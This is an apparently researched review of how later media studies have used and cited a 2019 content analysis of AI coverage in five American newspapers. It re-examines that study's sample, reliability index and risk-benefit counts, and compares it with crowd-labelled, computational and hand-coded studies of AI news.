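# How later research has used Chuan, Tsai and Cho's 2019 study of AI in American newspapers

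## The 2019 study: how it coded 399 articles and what it found

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019) is a content analysis of how five American newspapers covered artificial intelligence (AI) between 2009 and 2018. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho published it at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They sorted 399 articles into categories by fixed rules and counted the results. Later authors cite the study mainly for its claims that AI news is mostly about business, that it mentions benefits more often than risks, and that ethics was a small but growing subject. The study's numbers support the claims about business and ethics fairly well, but the claim about benefits is weaker than it sounds.

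Chuan, Tsai and Cho all worked at the University of Miami's School of Communication. Chuan, a computer scientist by training, was in interactive media. Tsai, who has a doctorate in advertising, and Cho were both in strategic communication. The three wanted to improve on Fast and Horvitz's 2017 study of the New York Times, which they criticised for covering only one newspaper and for lacking a theory of news.

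### Frames and topics

The study uses framing theory. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text. This selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. In that frame, certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgement, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

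Wording alone can strongly affect people's choices. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when the same option was described as resulting in 400 deaths. But Entman also cautions that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence readers, and Chuan and colleagues likewise say they do not assume that coverage causes opinion.

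Chuan, Tsai and Cho coded something narrower than Entman's idea of framing and easier to count. Following Strekalova's 2015 study of medical nanotechnology news, they separated a story's topic, or subject, from its frame, the perspective from which the reporter presents that subject. A story about hiring software has business as its topic whether the reporter follows one rejected applicant or surveys the labour market, but the frame differs. One article could have several topics and several frames.

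The coders recorded three aspects of each article's framing. The first was which risks and benefits of AI it mentioned. The second was whether it presented effects on individuals (personal framing) or on society as a whole (societal framing). The third was whether it was built on a single event or case, such as a product launch (episodic framing), or on the general context, such as how AI is changing whole industries (thematic framing). The second and third codes each had a middle category for mixtures.

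The episodic–thematic distinction goes back to the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares episodic stories to a telephoto lens and thematic stories to a wide-angle lens. The choice between them may shift blame. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) argued that television's episodic stories about poverty and terrorism lead viewers to hold private individuals responsible rather than governments.

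None of these codes captures causes or remedies, which are two of the four things a frame does on Entman's account. Entman also criticized content analyses that count positive and negative messages without considering how prominent each one is. The 2019 counts of risks and benefits are open to this criticism, since a headline about mass unemployment and a passing clause in the last paragraph each count as one article mentioning a risk. Chuan, Tsai and Cho partly addressed the problem by also scoring specificity, or how concretely an article described each risk or benefit, on a three-point scale.

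### Choosing the articles

Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched two news databases, LexisNexis Academic and ProQuest, for articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" published between January 2009 and 16 September 2018 in USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. The search included articles that dealt with AI only briefly, but missed any that used "machine learning" or "algorithms" without the phrase "artificial intelligence".

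They then drew a stratified sample, dividing the articles by newspaper and year and picking at random within each group, with more taken from the bigger groups. This kept the sample in proportion to the original coverage, which was very uneven. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the articles and the New York Post 14.

The five newspapers' article counts add up to 2,211, not the 2,485 that the study reports (this check and those below are this report's own). The difference of 274 is exactly the number of articles from the Los Angeles Times, so most likely someone added that newspaper twice. The error itself matters little. With either total, a proportional sample would take between 59 and 67 percent of its articles from the New York Times, or about 237 to 266 of the 399. The study is therefore mostly about New York Times coverage, which Fast and Horvitz had already largely covered.

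The sample is just as uneven over time. Chuan, Tsai and Cho do not list the number of articles per year, but their counts and percentages imply 43 for the six years from 2009 to 2014, 24 for 2015, 67 for 2016, 123 for 2017 and 142 for 2018. These figures add up to 399, matching the full sample. About five-sixths of the articles come from the last three years. The finding that entertainment was the leading topic in 2010 and 2011 is based on two articles in each year.

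### How well the coders agreed

Three graduate students coded the articles. Studies like this one need to measure intercoder reliability, or how far people coding the same texts agree, because otherwise the results might reflect one student's habits. The students were tested on 40 randomly chosen articles and averaged 0.8 on an index that Perreault and Leigh devised for marketing research in *Reliability of Nominal Data Based on Qualitative Judgments* (1989).

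The index corrects for the number of categories. Two coders tossing coins over a yes-or-no question will agree half the time, so raw agreement of 60 percent is poor there and much more impressive with ten categories. Muñoz Leiva, Montoro Ríos and Luque Martínez (2006), in *Assessment of Interjudge Reliability in the Open-Ended Questions Coding Process*, give the formula:

index = √[(A − 1/K) × K/(K − 1)]

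Here A is the share of judgements on which the coders agree and K is the number of categories. If A falls below 1/K, the index is zero. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 82 percent agreement with two categories and 68 percent with nine, the number of dominant topics in the study's results.

Muñoz Leiva and colleagues class scores between 0.7 and 0.9 as intermediate. The index tends to give high scores because it takes a square root, without which 0.8 would be 0.64. In their test, pairs of judges sorted 508 survey answers into 29 categories and averaged 0.748 on this index but 0.584 on Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) recommend alpha as the standard in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*.

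Rare categories are the bigger worry because, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out, they inflate the index. Suppose two coders each tick "runaway train" for 5 percent of articles, entirely at random. They will agree on 90.5 percent of articles, nearly always because both left the box empty, and score 0.90 on the index. Several of the risks in the 2019 study could be rare enough for this to matter. The index is also designed for two coders, not three, and the study reports only an average score, with none for individual variables. It seems reasonable to trust the coding of big, obvious categories such as business, and to be more cautious about the unusual risks.

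### Mostly business

Business and the economy was the dominant topic of 143 articles, science and technology of 96, and politics and policy of 49. The published percentages are 35.1, 23.6 and 12.0, which fit a base of about 407 articles. Out of 399, they would be 35.8, 24.1 and 12.3 percent, which are minor differences. When every topic an article touched is counted, business appeared in 264 articles (66.2 percent) and science and technology in 181 (45.4 percent).

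Two-thirds of the articles touched on business, but only about a third had it as their main subject, so "AI news is mostly about business" is true only in the first sense.

Of the 399 articles, 64.7 percent cited someone from a company, 29.1 percent cited a scientist, and 23.6 percent cited an expert from outside science, such as an ethics scholar. Journalists cited scientists more often in the early years and increasingly cited government sources from 2015.

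Most articles (61.2 percent) used episodic framing, while 26.8 percent used thematic framing and 12.0 percent mixed the two. Societal framing appeared in 48.1 percent of articles, personal framing in 25.3 percent, and a mix of both in 26.6 percent. Business stories tended to be episodic and personal, and were typically about a particular company or product, whereas stories about policy or about AI as a threat tended to be thematic and societal, and discussed AI in general.

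Chuan and colleagues fit these results to an older model in which coverage of a new issue passes through initial, scientific, human and political stages. They conclude that AI coverage was still early but had begun to move into the human and political stages. Politics and policy did rise from 22.4 percent of articles in 2016 to 37.3 percent in 2018. But they report only an overall share for societal framing, which cannot show a shift between stages over time.

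### Did benefits really outnumber risks?

Chuan, Tsai and Cho report that 211 of the 399 articles (52.9 percent) discussed at least one benefit and 190 (47.6 percent) discussed at least one risk. These figures are the usual basis for the claim that newspapers mentioned benefits more often than risks.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho also sorted every article into one of four groups according to whether it mentioned benefits, risks, both or neither. This breakdown has 195 articles with a benefit (96 with benefits only plus 99 with both) and 188 with a risk (89 with risks only plus 99 with both). The benefit total is 16 lower than in the other set of figures and the risk total is two lower, which reduces the lead of benefits over risks from 21 articles to seven.

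| Dominant topic | Benefits only | Risks only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 51 | 15 | 31 | 46 | 143 |
| Science and technology | 24 | 23 | 29 | 20 | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 6 | 16 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Threats | 0 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 34 |
| Ethics | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| All other topics | 12 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 52 |
| All articles | 96 | 89 | 99 | 115 | 399 |

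A lead of seven articles could easily be due to chance. The standard check, McNemar's test, compares only the 96 with the 89, because articles that mention both or neither favour no side. The statistic is (96 − 89)² / (96 + 89), or about 0.26, which gives a p-value of about 0.61. If benefits and risks were equally common in AI news, a sample would produce a gap at least this large about 61 percent of the time. The higher totals do not establish a difference either. If 211 and 190 are right and 115 articles still mentioned neither, the comparison becomes 94 against 73, with a p-value of about 0.10.

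The 2019 study also charts how many articles mentioned each type of benefit and risk. Economic benefits and improvements to human well-being appear in far more articles than any single type of risk. But the coding scheme divided benefits into three types and risks into at least eight. Broader categories collect more articles, so some of the difference comes from the coding scheme itself.

The finding about business stories is much firmer. If topic and tone were unrelated, about 34.4 of the 143 business articles would have mentioned only benefits and about 31.9 only risks. The actual counts were 51 and 15. Both gaps are nearly three times what chance would typically produce.

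Articles mentioned benefits more often than risks overall, but the pattern reverses when the business stories are excluded. Of the remaining 256 articles, 74 mentioned only risks and 45 only benefits (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.008). This split was made after the fact, so the exact p-value should be treated with some scepticism. Still, saying that business news about AI leaned towards benefits and other news leaned towards risks describes the data much better than saying that AI news as a whole favoured benefits.

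Even the headline gap is small compared with the one in coverage of nanotechnology, the field from which the 2019 study took much of its coding scheme. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports that, in a survey of twelve American publications, almost 71 percent of nanotechnology items highlighted a benefit and 24 percent noted a risk. By that standard, AI coverage in the 2010s was close to balanced.

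The study also coded each article's valence, meaning whether its overall treatment of AI was positive, negative or mixed. The number of negative articles grew, especially in 2018, but the total number of articles was also growing fast, so this count alone does not establish that coverage became more negative.

### Concrete risks and vague ones

Five risks scored higher on average for specificity than any benefit: misuse of AI, ethical problems, job loss, privacy and the technology's own shortcomings. Threats to human existence, unforeseeable risks and "runaway train" (the study does not define the label, but it suggests a technology moving beyond anyone's control) all scored relatively low. Reporters were much more concrete about who might lose a job to a machine than about how AI might endanger humanity.

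This is probably the most interesting result for anyone concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, but it depends on the least reliable part of the coding. Coders may have rarely encountered the risks with low scores, and the reliability index is least informative about rare categories. Two other details suggest that the coding was loose. "Threat to human existence" appears in the results but not in the study's list of coded risks, and four of the 34 articles whose main topic was threats were coded as mentioning no risk.

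### The rise of ethics

Ethics appeared in 8.1 percent of the articles from 2017 and 26.8 percent of those from 2018, which run only to mid-September. Based on the yearly totals above, that is about 10 of 123 articles in 2017 and about 38 of 142 in 2018. These numbers are small, but the increase is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance, since the difference is almost four standard errors in a standard test of two proportions.

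The rising percentages in the study's chart must count every article that touched on ethics, although the caption describes them as dominant topics. Ethics was the dominant topic of only 25 articles in the entire sample, or about 6 percent, but the chart's percentage for 2018 alone represents about 38 articles.

Chuan and colleagues also read the ethics stories closely. Some were about AI doing good, such as one on using it to fight the illegal wildlife trade. Most raised a general worry about privacy or misuse in the title, introduction or closing paragraphs but did not examine it. This seems to conflict with the high specificity scores for those same risks. The scores were probably high only in comparison with those for the benefits, which newspapers described even more vaguely.

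## Crowd-labelled and computer-based studies of AI news

Chuan and colleagues set out to improve on a far larger study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz collected the full text of every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in total. They split the articles into paragraphs and kept the just over 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context and because people labelling a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage.

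Fast and Horvitz then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents for each paragraph they labelled. Three workers read each paragraph and rated, on five-point scales, how closely it related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked yes or no for a list of hopes, such as better healthcare, and concerns, such as job losses, military uses and humans losing control of powerful AI systems. An article counted as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the midpoint of three, and pessimistic if it was below.

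### How many votes make a concern?

The workers agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70 percent of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. For the hopes and concerns, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers needed to tick a box for it to count. They tested different thresholds on one concern, military applications, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it. Precision is the share of labelled paragraphs that really express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that are labelled.

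| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

They required only one vote for a label because many of the concerns were rare, and a two-vote rule would have thrown away about two-fifths of the real cases. As a result, roughly one label in five was wrong.

The one-vote rule was certain to achieve perfect recall in this test because Fast and Horvitz did not check the paragraphs that no worker had ticked. They call the figure a proxy for this reason. The test also covered only one concern, and killer drones are probably easier to recognise than "absence of appropriate ethics". For rare concerns, the rule could produce many false labels even if workers were careful. If each worker wrongly ticked "loss of control" on one paragraph in 200, there would be about 120 false labels, and the whole thirty years contain only 231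 mentions of that concern.

### Hopeful coverage, growing fears

AI coverage in the New York Times fell to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years studied, and both kinds increased after 2009. The specific concerns changed more than this ratio did. The share of AI articles that raised concerns about loss of control more than tripled compared with the 1980s, and worry about jobs rose sharply. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common.

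Random labelling errors probably do not explain the rise in articles labelled "loss of control". They would add a similar share of false cases in every period, which would make a real increase look smaller. Article length is harder to rule out, because Fast and Horvitz counted an article if any of its paragraphs had the label. Articles that discussed AI at greater length were therefore more likely to be counted.

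### Why the two studies are not independent

| | Fast and Horvitz | Chuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | New York Times | Five, with about two-thirds of articles from the New York Times |
| Period | 1986 to mid-2016 | 2009 to September 2018 |
| Unit | Paragraph, then grouped by article | Whole article |
| Coders | Three paid online workers per paragraph | Three trained graduate students |
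| Labels | Named hopes and concerns | Topics, frames, and types of risk and benefit |
| Tone | Average rating on a five-point optimism scale | Positive, negative or mixed, plus separate counts of risks and benefits |

The last row explains much of the apparent disagreement between the findings, in which optimistic articles led by two or three to one but the 2019 study found a nearly even split between benefits and risks. The optimism scale included excitement about technical progress, so a story about a chess computer beating the world champion could count as optimistic without naming a benefit to anyone. Averaging also pushed most articles to one side or the other, whereas the 2019 study put articles with both risks and benefits in a separate group.

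Chuan and colleagues criticised Fast and Horvitz for using a single newspaper, but took most of their own articles from that newspaper. They also chose 2009 as their starting date because Fast and Horvitz had found that coverage began to rise sharply that year.

Later authors often cite the two papers together, which makes them look like independent confirmations. Few individual articles overlap, since about two-thirds of the 2019 sample dates from 2017 and 2018, after Fast and Horvitz's data end. But the same newsroom produced most of both samples. If New York Times editors had an unusual taste for hopeful technology stories, both sets of results would reflect it. The starting date also matters for the claim that coverage rose, because a study that starts where an earlier one found the beginning of a rise will also find a rise unless the trend reverses. The 2019 study's main addition here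 is the surge from 2016 onwards. It seems best to treat the pair as one long study of the New York Times, with four other newspapers included for the last decade.

### Fourteen clusters and four risks

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 1,249 came from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times. Their reference list does not include the 2019 paper, so this is a parallel study rather than an extension.

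The software scored each word in an article, giving higher scores to words that were common in that article and rare in the others. It then grouped articles with similar scores into 14 clusters, with each article in exactly one. Nguyen and Hekman chose a name for each cluster based on its most typical words, so the cluster with "car", "driving" and "autonomous" became "Autonomous Vehicles". They call the clusters frames, but most are topics in the 2019 study's sense. "A.I. & Healthcare", for example, is a subject, not a reporter's perspective on it.

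The four economic clusters contain 704 articles, or 23 percent, fewer than research and science (844) or society and culture (921). In the 2019 study, business was the most common dominant topic, at about 36 percent. The two studies differ in both their outlets and their categories. The later study's broad "Robots in Culture" cluster, for example, contains 691 articles, and other researchers might well have divided it.

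Nguyen and Hekman listed words that signalled each of four "data risks" and had the software search for them. Data bias, signalled by words such as "racism" and "discrimination", was the most common, appearing in 931 articles (30 percent). Surveillance followed with 756, cyber-war and cyber-crime with 621, and information disorder, such as fake news, with 279. Their chart shows data bias at 56.2 percent, apparently as a share of the articles that mentioned at least one of the four risks.

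Nguyen and Hekman conclude that data bias is the risk the news most often associates with AI. Their method cannot establish this, because their list of four risks left out job loss and human extinction. Job loss appears only as a cluster of 93 articles on the automation of labour. Chuan and colleagues used a longer list, and the risks they found mentioned most often included the technology's shortcomings, job loss and privacy. They also had a category for embedded bias, but did not name it among the leading risks. Their data are older, so bias may have become more prominent by 2021, but we cannot tell from Nguyen and Hekman's list whether it overtook job loss.

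Matching words also produces some false matches. The software found data bias in 61 of the 110 articles about AI weapons, but some of these may use "discrimination" in another sense, since in discussions of the laws of war it can mean telling soldiers from civilians. Still, two researchers checked 210 articles by hand and mostly agreed with the software, so such errors probably do not change the ranking.

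Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage became more critical over the decade, with more mentions of risks and a more negative tone. They measured tone by how closely an article's words were related to a list of positive and negative terms. On average, The New York Times was the most negative of the four outlets and Gizmodo the most positive, but the differences between outlets were small compared with the variation within each one.

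### A topic model of German news

Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, studied 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 that mentioned AI in the title or introduction. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The researchers choose the number of groups, and the model estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. An article can therefore be classed as mostly about investment and partly about regulation, whereas Nguyen and Hekman's method would have put it in one cluster.

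The model does not label the groups, so two people named them independently after the team had looked at the most probable words, the most distinctive words and some sample articles. The team settled on 26 groups, 25 of which made sense as topics, and sorted those 25 into six broad perspectives. The economic perspective was the largest, with seven topics, including trade fairs, company news and smart products.

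This supports the 2019 finding about business, using a different method in another country and language. In Germany, specialist technology outlets had the strongest economic emphasis, mainly because they covered so many new products, which casts some doubt on the idea that Nguyen and Hekman found a lower business share because they included two technology publications. Regional newspapers wrote more about local universities and research centres.

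Kieslich and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the growth of AI coverage and its "positive-optimistic and benefit-oriented" tone but, oddly, not for the dominance of business as a topic. The finding about tone is the weakest of the paper's well-known claims, and Kieslich and colleagues did not measure tone themselves. They base their conclusion that German coverage tends to emphasise economic benefits on the topics, and a topic model can show that an article is about investment in AI but not whether the reporter thinks the investment is wise.

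### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, complained that most of the largest studies took their data mainly from the New York Times, while the wider public tends to get its news from free websites. The criticism fits the 2019 study well but not Nguyen and Hekman's, which they also name, because the New York Times supplied the fewest articles of the four outlets in that study.

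Ryazanov and colleagues took a list of the world's 25 most visited English-language news sites and removed those that require a subscription. The remaining 18 included the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. This excluded the New York Times and the Washington Post but kept USA Today and the New York Post, which were both in the 2019 sample. They found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

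The method uses "semantic frames", which are different from news frames. A semantic frame is the type of situation a word calls up. For example, "warn" implies a speaker and a message. Software tagged the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out 19 frames related to danger, including warnings, weapons and risky situations. The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it.

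Some of that increase may have come from articles discussing AI more, since the average number of mentions per article rose by a third. But danger-related frames also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames tagged, and the share for warnings tripled. These shares do not depend on how much each article discussed AI.

A sentence about danger may present AI as the source of the danger or as a tool for detecting it, as with fraud or disease. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. These judgments are much stronger evidence of a change than the software's counts alone.

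The share of these sentences that described a vague threat, with no particular harm, roughly doubled. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as humans) stayed at about 1.9 percent. The new alarm was largely about fraud and other misuse, along with many vague threats.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) found a similar shift in 1,682 headlines from almost exactly the same twelve months, drawn from ten European and American newspapers that did include the New York Times. After ChatGPT's launch, positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent. The study accurately cites the 2019 paper for the jump in ethics coverage between 2017 and 2018. The tone of AI news therefore seems to have worsened whether or not the New York Times was in the sample, and the balance of risks and benefits reported in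 2019 is a poor guide to coverage published since.

### Language models as coders

More recent studies use large language models to read the articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles that described an effect of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort them using the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall. In the United States, right-leaning outlets focused most on malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets focused most on socioeconomic and environmental risks.

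Allaham and colleagues cite the 2019 paper on the growth of AI coverage and on news organisations' own biases about what to cover, and as one of the few earlier studies to deal explicitly with risks. All three uses are reasonable. The New York Times had some influence even here, because 31 of the 40 search terms came from its articles.

The same three researchers used a different list of risks in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covered 27 countries. This list included existential risks, which ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks ranked first. Threats to humanity's existence therefore do appear in the news when the coding scheme has a category for them. Neither study can test whether benefits outnumber risks, since both analysed only negative effects.

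Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, cite the 2019 paper less carefully. They use it to support the claim that early coverage focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. The claim is roughly right about ethics, but the 2019 study did not use productivity or efficiency as categories, and politics and policy was its third most common dominant topic. They also list it among studies that rely "exclusively on qualitative analysis of small samples". The sample was small, but the analysis consisted mostly of counts and statistical tests.

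Piper and Pearman's own study compared AI news with other news, which the 2019 study did not do. They used two language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimate that 33.1 percent of the North American articles about AI were negative, against 13 to 15 percent in the other regions, but that 40.8 percent of the North American articles on other subjects were negative too. By this measure, the North American outlets were more negative than the others in general, and somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects.

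The published instructions ask the language model how the story represents AI, even though these articles were chosen because AI was not a central topic. If the models answered that question literally, the 40.8 percent is not a reliable measure of how negative other news was. Still, a comparison with other news is needed to judge whether newspapers are especially critical of AI or especially lenient towards it, and Chuan and colleagues had nothing to compare their 399 articles with.

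## Later studies that code articles by hand

Several later teams returned to the 2019 paper's method of having people read each article. A reader can usually tell whether a journalist is praising or criticising AI, which word-matching software often cannot do. But hand coding depends heavily on how the researchers define their categories, and each team drew up its own. Some of these teams also describe the 2019 paper incorrectly.

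### A closer look at ethics news

Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, followed up on the finding that ethics stories were becoming more common but stayed shallow. In October 2018 they searched NexisUni, a news database, for English-language items published since 2013 in which a term for AI appeared within two words of a term such as "ethics" or "moral". After removing duplicates, broadcast transcripts, fiction and loosely related articles, they had 254 newspaper and magazine articles and blog posts.

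For each article, they recorded the ethical issues, any recommendations, any ethical theory or principle, the type of AI, and the tone. Two of them first coded every tenth article to settle the categories, but they report no score for how well the two agreed.

Of the 254 articles, 129 came from 2018, even though the search stopped in October. This fits the jump in ethics coverage that Chuan and colleagues found for the same year. Ouchchy and colleagues did not count AI articles unrelated to ethics, so their data does not show whether ethics took up a larger share of AI news.

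Most of the articles (173) were balanced or neutral in tone, 55 were critical and 26 were enthusiastic. The most common issues were prejudice (57 mentions), privacy (55), transparency (45) and job loss (39). None of the top ten issues is specifically about human extinction or losing control of AI, although "safety" (19 mentions) may include some of this. The search missed any article on an AI takeover that did not mention ethics or morals close to a term for AI, so it is a poor measure of how often newspapers covered such dangers.

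Ouchchy and colleagues also concluded that ethics coverage was shallow, and they had better evidence for it. Prejudice came up as an issue 57 times, but recommendations for dealing with biased AI came up only three times. They also note that 226 articles named no ethical theory or principle. That seems a rather academic test of depth, because a reporter can explain what is wrong with a biased hiring tool without naming an ethical theory.

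Their account of the 2019 paper has several errors. They call it a "literature review", but it was a content analysis of newspaper articles. This is probably a slip, because they go on to discuss its sample. More misleadingly, they say that most articles in that sample raised only general questions about ethics. Chuan and colleagues said this only about the 25 articles whose dominant topic was ethics.

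Ouchchy and colleagues also say that the 2019 paper featured the illegal wildlife trade and mentioned privacy only in passing, and they attribute this to its sampling method. But the wildlife story was only one example in the paper, and privacy was among the three most common risks. They also cite the paper for a "drastic rise" in coverage starting in 2014, but its yearly figures imply only 8 sampled articles for 2013 and 10 for 2014, so the steep rise came later.

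### From "Gate to heaven" to "Frankenstein's monster"

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, studied AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. They ran a topic model on 10,089 articles and coded 1,039 of them by hand. They marked 1,937 passages and grouped similar ones into ten frames, without starting from a list of frames. They then arranged the frames on a scale from utopian to dystopian. They do not report a measure of agreement between coders.

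"Gate to heaven", in which AI frees people from work altogether, is at the utopian end, and "Helping hand" is a milder version in which AI is a useful tool. Uncertainty and ethics are in the middle. The dystopian frames are "Conflict", "Shortcoming", "Kasparov syndrome" (machines may come to outclass people) and "Frankenstein's monster" (people have already lost control). Cools and colleagues found the last frame especially in stories about work, where AI often takes over somebody's job, even though the frame sounds like catastrophic risk.

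Cools and colleagues conclude that coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic over the whole period, as Fast and Horvitz had found for the New York Times. Their results make this less clear, because two of the three most prominent frames ("Helping hand", "Shortcoming" and "Conflict") are on the dystopian side. They also say that coverage leaned towards dystopia until the end of the 1990s, which Fast and Horvitz did not find.

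Cools and colleagues cite the 2019 paper often, but give its sample size as 300 when it was 399. Chuan and colleagues coded both topics and frames and tested how they were related, but Cools and colleagues use the paper as an example of research that examined frames without considering the topics in which they occurred.

The error that matters most for AI risk is Cools and colleagues' account of what the 2019 study found about specificity. They report that it found dystopian frames to be more specific than utopian ones, and say that they found a comparable pattern. But in the 2019 study, everyday risks such as job loss scored highest for specificity, while threats to human existence scored low. In the articles they coded themselves, Cools and colleagues found more dystopian examples and metaphors, but a metaphor about Frankenstein's monster, for instance, does little to describe a specific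 risk.

### Six frames in four countries

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) makes the most systematic use of the 2019 categories. It combines them with categories from other research on technology news to form six general frames, then tests predictions based partly on the 2019 results.

Zai and colleagues studied articles from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before the launch of ChatGPT. They chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, the Guardian and the Sun, Germany's Süddeutsche Zeitung and BILD, and Switzerland's Tages-Anzeiger and Blick. The study is a more independent check than most because it includes no articles from the New York Times, and the New York Post contributed almost nothing to the 2019 sample. However,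 Zai and colleagues merged the results for all eight newspapers, so the American ones cannot be compared with the rest.

The search produced 2,594 articles. Eleven trained coders dropped those that mentioned AI but did not discuss it, which left 1,588. They recorded every frame in these articles, who put it forward and, for three of the six frames, whether it favoured AI. An article could be counted many times, and the average was a little over four frames per article.

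The coders' agreement on frames was 0.70 on Brennan and Prediger's kappa. The 2019 study used an index equal to the square root of this kappa, so 0.70 is about 0.84 on its scale. That is slightly higher than the 2019 study's 0.8, even though the coders had a harder task.

Adding up the results that Zai and colleagues published for each type of speaker gives these totals:

| Frame | Favourable | Unfavourable | All | Share |
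|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (practical uses, or concrete harm) | 2,044 | 588 | 2,632 | 38.5% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | not coded | not coded | 1,182 | 17.3% |
| Boon and bane (salvation or doom) | 802 | 277 | 1,079 | 15.8% |
| Economic consequences | 764 | 202 | 966 | 14.1% |
| Ethics and morality | not coded | not coded | 588 | 8.6% |
| Public accountability | not coded | not coded | 301 | 4.4% |
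| Other | not coded | not coded | 93 | 1.4% |
| Total | 3,610 | 1,067 | 6,841 | |

Of the 4,677 frames with a position, 77 percent favoured AI. This is a far bigger lead than the one in the 2019 study.

Much of the difference may come from the studies' categories. Chuan and colleagues counted the technology's shortcomings and ethical problems as risks, whereas Zai and colleagues put both into frames that count as neither favourable nor unfavourable. Counting all the uncertainty and ethics frames as unfavourable would lower the favourable share from 77 to 56 percent. But the ethics frame also includes stories about AI reducing human bias, so the share by the 2019 study's standard is probably between those two figures.

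### Why people and software disagreed

Zai and colleagues also analysed the articles with software, to see whether this would lead to the same conclusions. They used a topic model that takes sentiment into account, so that hopeful and alarming articles on the same subject can end up in different topics. Two of the researchers then matched each of the model's 100 topics to a frame and a position, based on its 15 most characteristic words. For example, they classed a topic with the words "firm", "investor", "boom" and "venture" as economic optimism.

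Like the coders, the software found that progress was the most common frame, at 29.6 percent. But within both the progress and economic frames, it found mostly unfavourable positions, where the coders had found mostly favourable ones.

Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's inability to take account of context. An article about a program that spots tumours early, for example, will be full of words such as "cancer" and "death", but anyone reading it can see that it presents AI favourably. The two methods also measured different things, since the coders counted individual frames and the software estimated how prevalent each frame was in a whole article. Because of the disagreement, Zai and colleagues say that their results do not clearly support the prediction that favourable positions would dominate. This seems too cautious, because the judgements of eleven people who read the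 articles are better evidence of whether a passage favours AI than the output of a model, which two people had to interpret from lists of 15 words.

The two methods' results differed even more on who was speaking. The coders attributed 62.6 percent of frames to journalists and 3.2 percent to politicians, while the software attributed 14.6 percent to journalists and 32.8 percent to politicians. The software looked for names, and reporters rarely name themselves in their articles but often name politicians who say nothing about AI. Zai and colleagues report no significant difference between the two sets of results (p = 0.22), but the test statistic they give, 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001.

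The 2019 study found that nearly two-thirds of articles cited someone from a company. By these later figures, business people supplied 36 percent of the frames that did not come from journalists, and scientists supplied 31 percent. Companies were therefore prominent, but reporters did most of the framing.

### What Zai and colleagues took from the 2019 paper

Zai and colleagues say that the 2019 study found a growing *proportion* of negative coverage, but the study's text reports only a growing *number* of negative articles. The proportion may well have grown too, since Chuan and colleagues coded most articles from before 2015 as positive or mixed, though there were very few articles in those years.

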